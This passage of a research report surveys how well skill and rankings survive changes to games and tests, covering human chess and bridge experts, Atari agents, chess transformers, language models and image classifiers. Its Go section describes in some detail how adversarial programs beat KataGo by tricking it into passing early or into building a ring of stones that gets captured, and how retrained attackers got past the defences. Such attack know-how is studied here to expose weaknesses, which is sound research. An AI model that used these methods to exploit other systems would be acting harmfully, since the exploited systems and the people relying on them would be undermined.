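To measure how much weaker the experts had become, the researchers gave only the second version to 24 club players. The strongest group solved it 63% of the time, the middle group 13% and the weakest never. These results were similar to those of international masters, masters and candidate masters, respectively, on the first version, although each club group was about three standard deviations weaker than the experts it matched. That gap is about 600 Elo points, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 97% in ordinary games.

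The estimate is rough because each group was small, and two groups that both scored zero may still have differed in skill. The experts had also already seen nearly the same position before they got the version without the smothered mate, which may have helped them.

A second experiment gave similar results with more ordinary positions. The researchers gave 36 experts five minutes to find the best move in each of five positions. On the four harder positions, candidate masters found the best move 35% of the time, while average club players found it 47% of the time when the familiar alternative was absent. On the easiest position, every expert found the best move, but fewer than half of the average club players did when the familiar alternative was present.

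Twelve other experts looked at the problems and guessed how many players would find the best solution.

| Players | First experiment: guess | First experiment: result | Second experiment: guess | Second experiment: result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| International masters* | 86% | 50% | 97% | 92% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% | 89% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | 59% | 0% | 73% | 35% |

*\*Including grandmasters in the second experiment*

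The people who guessed were too optimistic about every group, especially the weakest. They had seen both solutions first, which probably made the better one seem obvious. People who know what is unusual about a variant may likewise underestimate how much trouble it will cause others.

The players who failed all looked for something better than the first solution, and they spent about as long looking as those who succeeded. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* proposes that the first idea keeps directing players' attention, even while they believe they are considering alternatives.

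Higher-rated players were still more likely to escape the trap. In the second experiment, each extra 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the best move by 1.82. In Elo's formula, 100 points multiply the odds of beating an opponent by 1.78, so rating differences mattered about as much here as in ordinary games. They mattered more in the first experiment, where each extra 100 points multiplied the odds by 3.67. But the curve fitted to those results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance of success, so the grandmasters' perfect record may have involved some luck.

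A third experiment tested 12 specialists in one line of play. They first saw a position in which a standard plan worked, then one in which a small difference ruled it out. A third position kept that difference but added others that made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan in the third position, and none of the other seven players did. The four who found it had a median rating of 2547, compared with 2258 for the rest.

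### Memory for shuffled pieces and cards

Memory experiments can break up familiar patterns more thoroughly. In the classic version, a chess player sees a position for a few seconds and then tries to rebuild it. Experts do far better than novices when the position comes from a real game. For years, psychologists believed this advantage disappeared when the pieces stood on random squares.

*Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* reviewed experiments that showed players random positions for 3 to 10 seconds and found that strong players generally kept a small advantage in recall. The earlier belief that they had no advantage came partly from treating small differences as no difference. Random positions therefore shrink the gaps between players much more than they change the average order. Freestyle chess is a milder change, because the pieces soon form familiar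 patterns.

In bridge, players normally sort their 13 cards by suit, and by rank within each suit. Earlier studies scrambled both orderings at once. *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts* (2025) varied them separately, which gave four kinds of hand. The analysis included 50 experts, each with at least ten years' experience and 10,000 hours of training, and 50 people who knew playing cards but not bridge. In one task, both groups saw each of 40 hands for five seconds and then reconstructed it.

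Scrambling the ranks had no clear effect on how many cards either group recalled. Scrambling the suits reduced recall by about 14 percentage points on average, and by more for experts. The published test statistics imply that experts lost about 23 points and the others about 5, which would have reduced the experts' lead from about 29 points to 12.

The experts probably kept that lead by concentrating on the high cards, which matter most in bidding. In the questionnaire, 88% said they had done this. Averaged over all four kinds of hand, their recall of high cards was about 33 percentage points higher than the other group's.

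In a second task, participants studied whole hands and later had to recognise them. *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts* combined speed and accuracy into one score, on which experts did better only when the suits were sorted. Even then, they noticed a change to a single high card no more often than chance. The same change of format can thus shrink experts' advantage in one task and leave them no clear advantage in another.

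The two groups also differed greatly in experience. The experiment shows how much bridge players' advantage over non-players depends on sorted suits, but it doesn't show whether the best experts would remain the best.

### Professionals in laboratory games

Economists have tested a more distant kind of transfer by asking whether professional footballers who have learned to be unpredictable when taking penalties can also be unpredictable in a card game. Penalty takers need this skill because a goalkeeper who can guess the direction of the shot is more likely to save it.

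In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) paired professional kickers with goalkeepers in a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. Each player secretly chose one of two cards, and the two choices together determined the kicker's chance of winning.

| | Goalkeeper plays A | Goalkeeper plays B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kicker plays A | 60% | 95% |
| Kicker plays B | 90% | 70% |

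If the kicker plays A 36% of the time, the kicker wins 79% of rounds whichever card the goalkeeper chooses. The goalkeeper can keep the kicker from winning more than that by playing A 45% of the time. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Each choice must also be independent of the last, because an opponent could exploit a pattern.

The footballers came close to these frequencies, and their successive choices looked independent. Students did much worse. The footballers also played close to equilibrium in a four-card game they had never seen, which suggested that they had learned a general skill.

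Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) found the opposite in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*. They tested students, professional bridge players, leading poker players and American professional soccer players in the same kinds of game. All four groups generally failed to play close to the equilibrium. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the professionals probably couldn't transfer their skill at randomising to an unfamiliar setting.

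The two studies used different footballers, so both results could be correct. But *Does Experience Teach?* (Wooders, 2010) reanalysed the original data and found problems there too. Footballers who played a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second, which would not happen if their choices were independent. A kicker who plays A 30% of the time in the first half and 42% in the second averages the ideal 36%, but an opponent could exploit either half. On this test and others, the students were closer to the equilibrium than the professionals.

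The evidence that this skill transfers is therefore weak. The games also can't show whether better footballers play them better because, as in rock-paper-scissors, any mixture of choices scores the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium perfectly.

### Why experts can lose more and stay ahead

Chess psychologists attribute much of expertise to chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single units and associates with good moves. Chunks explain why experts do much worse when positions are random or come from unfamiliar openings. But experts also have general knowledge, such as how pieces work together or which cards matter, and this can survive a change that breaks up the patterns. Lane and Chang argue in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience* that such knowledge also contributes to memory. The second 2025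 bridge experiment supports both explanations, since visual familiarity and abstract knowledge each helped experts recall hands.

The results are mixed on who loses most. Experts lost more than novices when the deep rules of bridge changed and when the suits were scrambled. Among the chess experts, the strongest lost least. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* (Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that more experienced StarCraft II players seemed to cope slightly better with large changes in play, although it measured how quickly players acted, not how often they won.

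Difficulty explains some of this disagreement. The smothered mate didn't hurt the performance of grandmasters, who found the better solution anyway, or of the weakest club players, who couldn't find it even without the distraction. Candidate masters' performance dropped the most because the problem was just within their ability. On the easiest problem in the second experiment, the distraction hurt average club players instead. A study that compares only two skill levels on one task could therefore find that experts' performance drops more or less than others', depending on how hard the task is.

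Experts can also lose more than weaker players when the rules change without being more rigid. With a correlation of 0.9 between versions, the shared-skill model predicts that a player 600 points above average will lose 60 points of that lead in the variant, while a player 100 points above average will lose only 10. To show that experts are especially inflexible, an experiment would have to find that they lose more than the model predicts.

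Bridge experts still beat novices under new rules, which is unsurprising because large leads in skill rarely reverse. Experts of similar skill should swap places far more often, but most of these experiments had too few players to detect that. The work on openings comes closest to testing this because it compared experts with one another. In that work, a change of position outweighed a 200-point difference in general skill.

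## Experiments that changed the game for trained programs

Researchers can freeze a trained program so that it stops learning, then test it on both the original game and a variant. A frozen program doesn't tire or improve between games, and it can play thousands of them. Experiments on programs can therefore measure skill transfer more precisely than experiments on people, although the results may not apply to people.

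### Easier versions of Atari games

Researchers often test learning programs, usually called agents, on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. An agent sees the screen and learns by trial and error which joystick moves raise its score. Most studies test an agent on the same game it trained on, so a high score doesn't show what the agent has learned to respond to.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. They intended most changes to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Agents trained only on the original games then played the altered versions.

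Pong shows why this can go wrong. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Its height nearly always matches the ball's, so an agent can return shots by watching that paddle instead of the ball. In the altered version, the computer's paddle stands still after hitting the ball until the agent returns it. The ball moves as before and the opponent is no harder to beat, but the agent can no longer use the opponent's paddle to tell where the ball is.

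The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. DQN, a widely used agent, scored 19 in the original and −15 in the altered version. *HackAtari* by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar drop for another agent, PPO, from 16 to −13. When the researchers trained PPO on the altered version from the start, it scored 18, so that version can be learned just as well. The original agents had learned a shortcut, a cue that works during training but isn't what the task is about. Maps of which parts of the screen affected their decisions would not have revealed the shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

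Blüml and colleagues also had people play 15 of the games and one variant of each. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. This report uses 128, the number left after exclusions, which works out to eight or nine people per game. The table compares the participants with IMPALA, the agent that handled the changes best.

| Game | Change | IMPALA: original | IMPALA: variant | People: original | People: variant |
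|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 33 | 35 | 18 | 36 |
| Pong | Opponent stops after hitting the ball | 9 | 6 | −15 | −12 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 11,514 | 8,252 | 238 | 287 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer turns red | 94 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Kangaroo | No enemies | 6,244 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | New maze | 3,652 | 631 | 997 | 674 |

IMPALA's margin over random play fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, while people improved in 13. Its average over a wider set of variants still exceeded the level of expert human players in the original games, so a program can lose a large share of its performance and remain strong in absolute terms.

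The comparison makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are. People always played the variant last, after about half an hour with the original, and could keep learning as they played. The researchers also picked these 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them. Of the other 17 variants they tested, IMPALA lost more than half its score in only six.

Some of the easier games were also harder for a program to score in. In Kangaroo, agents had earned points by punching monkeys instead of rescuing the young kangaroo, and the variant had no monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO scored 0 in this variant even after training on it. This is at least partly a failure to learn the variant, whereas the failure in Pong is clearly one of transfer.

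### Whether the agents kept their order

Five of the agents have published scores for all 15 games, so their rankings in the originals and the variants can be compared. In one variant, all five scored 0. Across the other 14, the Spearman correlation between the agents' rankings in the original and in the variant averaged only 0.13. The best agent in the original was still the best in five of these 14 variants, compared with about three expected by chance.

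Much of this disorder means little. All five agents scored between −1 and −3 in the Boxing variant, slightly worse than random play, so their order there is noise. Their scores in the original game were also close, from 92 to 99. The shared-skill model predicts that agents this close will often swap places even when their skills transfer well.

Other reversals are too large to dismiss. In Pong, which also has scores for a sixth agent, IMPALA came fifth in the original game but first in the variant, where it scored 6 points and no other agent did better than −13. In Asterix, it had the lowest score in the original and, by a wide margin, the highest in the variant. Overall, IMPALA led in three of the 15 original games and seven of the variants. Someone who chose an agent by its original score would often have picked one that had learned a fragile way of playing.

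An agent's input also matters. An ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its boxer turned red. A version given black-and-white outlines of the objects scored 96 with either colour, because the outlines didn't show colour. Blüml and colleagues found that agents given outlines still did badly in most games where the rules or the behaviour of other characters had changed, so removing one shortcut doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned the intended skill.

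### Chess programs that don't look ahead

Strong chess programs usually search through possible continuations before they move. Two research teams instead trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to choose a move from the current position alone. Both teams trained their models on Stockfish-evaluated positions from Lichess games. They then tested the models on freestyle chess, which Lichess calls Chess960, and their results seem to conflict.

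Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested the smallest of their three models. It reached a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary blitz but only 1539 in Chess960, playing almost entirely against bots. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a larger model that reached 1550 in ordinary bullet and 1571 in Chess960. At face value, the first model's rating was 515 points lower in Chess960 than in ordinary chess, while the second's was 21 points higher.

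Lichess ratings can't show whether either model played worse, because each format has its own rating pool. Mészáros and colleagues also ran tournaments in which their model faced the same five opponents in both games, Stockfish at its five weakest settings (levels 0 to 4). Each pair played 100 games. The ratings in the table average about zero within each tournament.

| Player | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
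|---|---:|---:|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 |
| Transformer | 88 | −110 |

The transformer fell from third place in ordinary chess to fifth in Chess960, and its rating fell by 198 points. That figure understates the loss, because the ratings must average zero and a fall by one player therefore raises the others' ratings. The transformer was 105 points above the average of the five Stockfish levels in ordinary chess and 132 below it in Chess960, a loss of 237 points. It scored 61% of the available points in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960.

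Despite this, the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.83. The five Stockfish levels kept their order, and the gap between the strongest and weakest hardly changed (458 points in one game and 467 in the other). This is unsurprising, because the levels are the same program and differ only in how much error the researchers add. If a pool is mostly near-copies, the rank correlation can be high even when the one different player transfers badly.

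The tournament may understate the loss. Each Chess960 game began after full-strength Stockfish had made ten moves for both sides, so the transformer never had to handle the opening. When Mészáros and colleagues gave it the starting positions, it often played common first moves from standard chess. In 72% of the 959 unfamiliar set-ups, it moved the d-pawn (the queen's pawn in standard chess) or the neighboring c-pawn two squares forward, though the queen was often no longer behind either of them. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in 28%.

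### Why the Lichess rating hardly moved

A rating is relative to its pool, so a model's rating will hold steady if shuffled positions weaken its opponents as much as the model, and fall if they weaken its opponents less. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is why the two tests differ. Stockfish searches for good moves the same way from any starting position, while people rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns that a shuffled start takes away. The fall in the DeepMind model's rating fits this explanation, since most of its opponents were bots, and many bots search. But Ruoss and colleagues don't report how many Chess960 games the model played, and its rating of 1539 is close to the 1500 at which Lichess starts every account.

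The Cambridge model's own Lichess record is a poor test of the idea, because its opponents changed along with the game.

| | Bullet | Blitz | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rating | 1550 | 1493 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 51% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Games played | 100 | 55 | 100 | 50 |
| Games against people | 14% | 13% | 57% | 76% |
| Opponents' average rating | 1572 | 1544 | 2041 | 1650 |
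| Score | 44.5% | 52.5% | 30% | 30% |

The model's rating was 21 points higher in Chess960 than in bullet, but the model outranked a smaller share of the players, 42.9% instead of 48.5%. A given rating evidently corresponds to a lower place in the Chess960 pool than in the bullet pool. Ratings also aren't equivalent between the two ordinary formats, because the model outranked more players with 1493 in blitz than with 1550 in bullet.

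The lower percentile doesn't prove that the model got worse either. Lichess players choose whether to play Chess960, and those who do may be stronger than the average bullet player. The fall of 5.6 percentage points could also easily be chance, because each rating has a typical error of about 50 points. If ratings in a pool have a standard deviation of 400, 50 points near the middle correspond to about 5 percentage points.

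The model's rating of 1571 is also hard to reconcile with its opponents' average rating. By Elo's formula, a player who scores 30% against opponents rated 2041 has performed at about 1894. A mixture of very strong and fairly weak opponents could explain the difference. For example, a 1571 player should score about 29% against 55 opponents rated 2500 and 45 rated 1480, whose average is also 2041. The published averages don't show whether the model's opponents were this divided, so they can't be used to correct its rating.

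A model's rating can depend heavily on its opponents even when the game stays the same. In ordinary blitz, DeepMind's largest model reached 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. The 596-point difference is larger than the smaller model's apparent loss from switching to Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, bots play on in lost positions where people would resign, and the model sometimes failed to finish off games it was winning. Second, the two pools rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Third, bots may be better at punishing the model's occasional tactical mistakes.

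The tournament against Stockfish is the best evidence on the Cambridge model because the opponents stayed the same in both games. Changing the game made the model much weaker relative to programs that search. How it would do against a fixed group of people in both games is unknown.

### Stranger positions and a different goal

The model coped much better with some other unfamiliar positions. Mészáros and colleagues had removed from its training data every position that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as one with three white queens. They then gave it 1,000 puzzles with such positions and 1,000 ordinary ones. It fully solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones. Most of what it had learned evidently still applied with an extra queen on the board, although the two sets may not have been equally hard.

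Horde is a much bigger change. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The model still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it came last in a tournament against five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that can play variants. It won 76 of its 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its table of results and the model's overall score of 15% show that 76 is the total.) On Lichess, the model outranked only 8.4% of Horde players.

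The model's ability to make legal moves transferred far better than its ability to choose good ones. A test that counted only legal moves would have given the model almost as high a score in Horde as in ordinary chess, where 99.9% of its moves were legal.

### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one at Go

A program can also fail when the rules stay the same and only the opponent changes. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

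The attacker had to follow the normal rules, but it could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. It trained against KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. KataGo, by contrast, learned by playing against copies of itself.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The first attack tricked KataGo into passing while some of the attacker's stray stones still stood in KataGo's territory, so that territory didn't count under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so this attack depended on an unusual feature of the rules.

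Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early. The original attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, which was about as strong as before in normal play. But a new attacker trained against it exposed a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or so before the capture.

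| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With passing defence | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| With passing defence | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| No defence | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| No defence | 10 million | 72% | 50 |
| Trained on ring positions | 32 | 0% | 50 |
| Same, after more training for the attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 400 |
| Same, after more training for the attacker | 100,000 | 17.5% | 40 |

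The attacker's 95.7% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 540 points on the Elo scale. A rating based only on those games would put the attacker far above the best human players. But the results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker.

The attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, as local best response does for poker programs. KataGo's high rating had shown no sign of the problem. People had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited either weakness.

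More search made KataGo harder to beat, but searching 10 million positions took over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried another defence by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old attacker could no longer win a game in 50 against a version that searched only 32 positions per move.

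Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing power as before. It won 47% of its games against the new version at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way. The earlier 0-for-50 result had therefore shown only that KataGo was safe from one particular opponent. The defence did make the attack require more computing power, and Wang and colleagues think that much more defensive training of this kind might make it impractical.

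Tests on other Go programs were also misleading. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and without further training it won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero when it searched 100,000 positions per move. Leela Zero had the same weakness as KataGo, but the attacker was too closely fitted to KataGo's replies to exploit it reliably.

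## Language models and image classifiers on altered tests

The chess and Go programs in the last section each learned one game. Language models learn from huge collections of text that developers rarely publish, so outsiders often can't tell whether a test question is new to a model. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by altering the tests. Whether the models' scores fall on an altered test is a separate question from whether the models still rank in the same order.

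### Familiar, unfamiliar and random chess positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked language models for the best move in 500 familiar, 500 unfamiliar and 500 random positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. They created the unfamiliar positions by playing ten random moves for each side, and none was in the database. For the random positions, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

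Stockfish measured how much value each move lost, capped at 10 pawns, and an illegal move counted as a loss of 10. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-5 also ran at a moderate one. The table shows the average loss in pawns, followed by the share of illegal moves.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning* | GPT-5, moderate reasoning* |
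|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 0.14 (0.2%) | 0.35 (2.2%) | 0.56 (3.0%) | 0.09 (0%) |
| Unfamiliar | 2.07 (8.2%) | 4.34 (17.0%) | 4.41 (21.0%) | 0.70 (0%) |
| Random | 7.29 (51.6%) | 8.30 (72.0%) | 8.38 (65.0%) | 2.87 (12.4%) |

*\*From a second analysis that read the moves in another notation and used a shallower Stockfish search*

Every model did far worse as the positions became stranger, but Gemini stayed ahead of Claude in all three groups. The models' ranking therefore seems to have transferred even though their level of performance did not.

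Gemini's lead over Claude is less certain than it looks. In familiar positions, the two models' legal moves were about equally good, with average losses of roughly 0.12 and 0.13 pawns, so Gemini led almost entirely because it made fewer illegal moves. In random positions, 200 of Claude's 500 answers hit a length limit, and nearly all of those counted as illegal moves. Without them, Claude's illegal-move rate drops to 54%, close to Gemini's 52%. Although the remaining answers aren't a random sample, it is uncertain which model did better in random positions. Gemini clearly chose better legal moves only in the unfamiliar positions.

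The reasoning setting affected the order more than the positions did. GPT-5 had the highest average loss in every group with minimal reasoning and the lowest in every group with moderate reasoning. This doesn't show that GPT-5 was the best of the three, because the other two might have improved as much. But a ranking at the lowest settings may not hold at the usual ones. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models play full games of chess at their default settings, GPT-5.2 finished about 700 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have overtaken all of these.

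The experiment also can't separate the effects of novelty and difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, lost 0.04 pawns per move in its best group and 0.54 in its worst, a 14-fold increase. GPT-5's loss with minimal reasoning rose 15-fold, although the cap of 10 pawns limited the increase. Part of the increase must therefore come from random positions being harder, or at least from mistakes in them leading to larger losses.

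Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves better evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and Leela never broke them. But the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with the attack, which rules out most moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9% of the others, so almost all of its remaining illegal moves came when it was in check. Even when they weren't in check, though, the models made more illegal moves in random positions than in unfamiliar ones.

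Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss in random positions by about 5.5 pawns, its largest absolute improvement. Pleiss and colleagues instead emphasise that the loss in random positions was about 16 times the loss in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times with moderate reasoning. They suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. The absolute improvement is hard to reconcile with this suggestion, because memorised positions should help little on a board that nobody has seen before.

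### A small model that specialises in puzzles

A narrow test can also rank models misleadingly. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a tiny language model, KinGPT, only on chess positions paired with their best moves. It has 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The best version learned from 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles.

This version found a correct move in 85% of 600 positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a model with 3 billion parameters whose training included chess games, puzzles and commentary, found one in 28%. KinGPT also scored higher than C1-4B, a chess-trained model with 4 billion parameters, by 70% to 54% on puzzles from 20 categories. That comparison is less exact because the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles.

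Another version of KinGPT, trained only on positions from full games, found a correct move 2% of the time and made a legal move 28% of the time. The two kinds of training may therefore teach different skills, even though both consist of finding the best move. But this version was trained on only about 55,000 positions, so the difference could also come from the amount of data.

Tang argues that a high puzzle score doesn't show a general understanding of chess, since a model built only for puzzles can get one. But Tang tested KinGPT only on puzzles, so nobody knows how far it would fall in a ranking based on full games.

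### Newer models and changed rules

Newer models can still fail when a test contradicts what they know. *SciGame* (October 2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, could discover scientific laws from observations. Given four observations per law, the models discovered real laws from a historical collection 58.6% of the time on average. When the researchers altered those laws, every model scored zero.

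Prior knowledge may have misled the models, as *SciGame* suggests, but four observations may also have been too few to work out an unfamiliar law. A model that already knows a real law only has to recognise it. Because all nine models scored zero on the altered laws, these results can't show whether the models would have ranked in the same order as on the real ones.

On a second collection of laws, hard enough to lower scores without reducing them to zero, success averaged 21.3% on real laws and 8.9% on altered ones. When the models could adapt their observations as they went, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the altered laws rose from 9.7% to 16.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%, below that of Qwen3.7 Plus, which scored 6.9% both times. These three models' rates are all multiples of 1/72, so Terra's fall may represent only five fewer successes.

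Rewording a game without changing it does much less harm. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on several disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. One version numbers the squares from 1 to 9 so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A player then gets three in a row by collecting three numbers that add up to 15.

Over 100 games per version, most models played about as well as before. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS did worse in a harder version of the number game, and two other models did worse when the rules were written as a story. The models often recognised tic-tac-toe in the less disguised versions, so they may have recalled a known strategy. Tic-tac-toe is also simple enough to work out from scratch, so these results are weak evidence about harder games.

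### Rebuilding the standard image tests

Most of these experiments involve too few models to measure order transfer well. Studies of image classifiers, which label the object in a picture, have compared hundreds of them. Developers had spent almost a decade trying to raise the classifiers' scores on two standard tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some researchers feared that the classifiers had become good at those particular pictures and would do worse on new ones.

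In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, using pictures from the same sources and the original procedures for choosing and labelling them. Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, but the ranking hardly changed. The table shows a few of the classifiers they tested, of which there were at least 31 on CIFAR-10 and at least 65 on ImageNet.

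| Test | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

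The changes in rank among the top ImageNet classifiers mean little. The best four were within 0.4 percentage points of one another on the original test, and each score on the new test was uncertain by about 0.9 points in either direction.

If tuning to the old tests had inflated the scores, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their developers had the longest history of results to learn from. In fact they tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, the results closely followed the formula

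new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

with both accuracies in per cent. Classifiers that scored 95% and 90% on the original test would score about 88% and 79% on the new one, so a gap of 5 points grows to about 8.5. On ImageNet, the multiplier was 1.11.

However, whether the best classifiers were the most robust depends on how the drop in accuracy is measured. PyramidNet, the best classifier, lost the fewest percentage points but had the largest proportional increase in errors. Its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of the weakest CIFAR-10 classifier in the table less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

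Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the ImageNet pictures they had collected, accuracy returned almost to its original level. Small decisions about which pictures to include had therefore lowered scores by more than 10 points while barely changing how the classifiers ranked.

### Where accuracy stays on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on pictures like those it had trained on against its accuracy on a different set. To keep scores from bunching near 100%, they converted each accuracy to a position on a bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

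The points fell close to a straight line for many kinds of change. Accuracy on the original test explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and 98.4% on satellite pictures taken in later years. Old methods and new neural networks fell on the same line, and training a model for longer or on more data moved it along that line.

This close fit comes partly from the wide range of models, since correlations fall when all the models are similar. But a wide range doesn't guarantee a close fit. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, accuracy on the original test explained 88% of the variation in accuracy among models that had already trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those that hadn't. The line relating the two accuracies also differed between the groups.

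The pattern did not hold for pictures of tissue from breast cancer patients. Models had to decide whether each picture contained a tumour, and the hospitals differed in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

### How the best models can become the worst

The ranking of models can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite pictures. They deliberately made the region shown in a picture a misleading clue to what it contained, and gave many pictures wrong labels. Among classifiers that had learned every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on pictures like the training ones did worse on ordinary satellite pictures without the misleading clue.

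The usual positive relationship returned when the labels were correct, despite the misleading clue. It also returned, more weakly, among classifiers that hadn't fully memorised the wrong labels. The reversal therefore required both the clue and memorised errors.

Wrong labels have this effect because no real feature of the picture explains them, so a classifier must use irrelevant details to reproduce them. Suppose it answers "airport" whenever its total score for a picture is above zero, and a picture of an airport scores 3. In a new setting, each irrelevant detail it uses lowers the score by 0.5 on average. With four such details, the score falls to 1 and the answer is still right, but with ten it falls to −2 and the answer is wrong.

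More training data can make this worse. The classifier learns more about the real features, which raises its accuracy on similar pictures, but it also has more wrong labels to memorise. Sanyal and colleagues showed this in a simplified model and proved that, under certain conditions, errors in the new setting become more likely as the classifier uses more irrelevant details. They had to make many labels false to get a reversal, including about half the labels in the satellite experiment, so their results show only that a reversal is possible.

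### Small changes that reorder language models

Leaderboards for language models can change order even when the questions stay the same. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They then altered the test in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who knows the answers, such as always putting the correct answer in the same position. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The last column averages the four altered tests.

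| Model | Normal test | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D | Average, A to D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yi-34b | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
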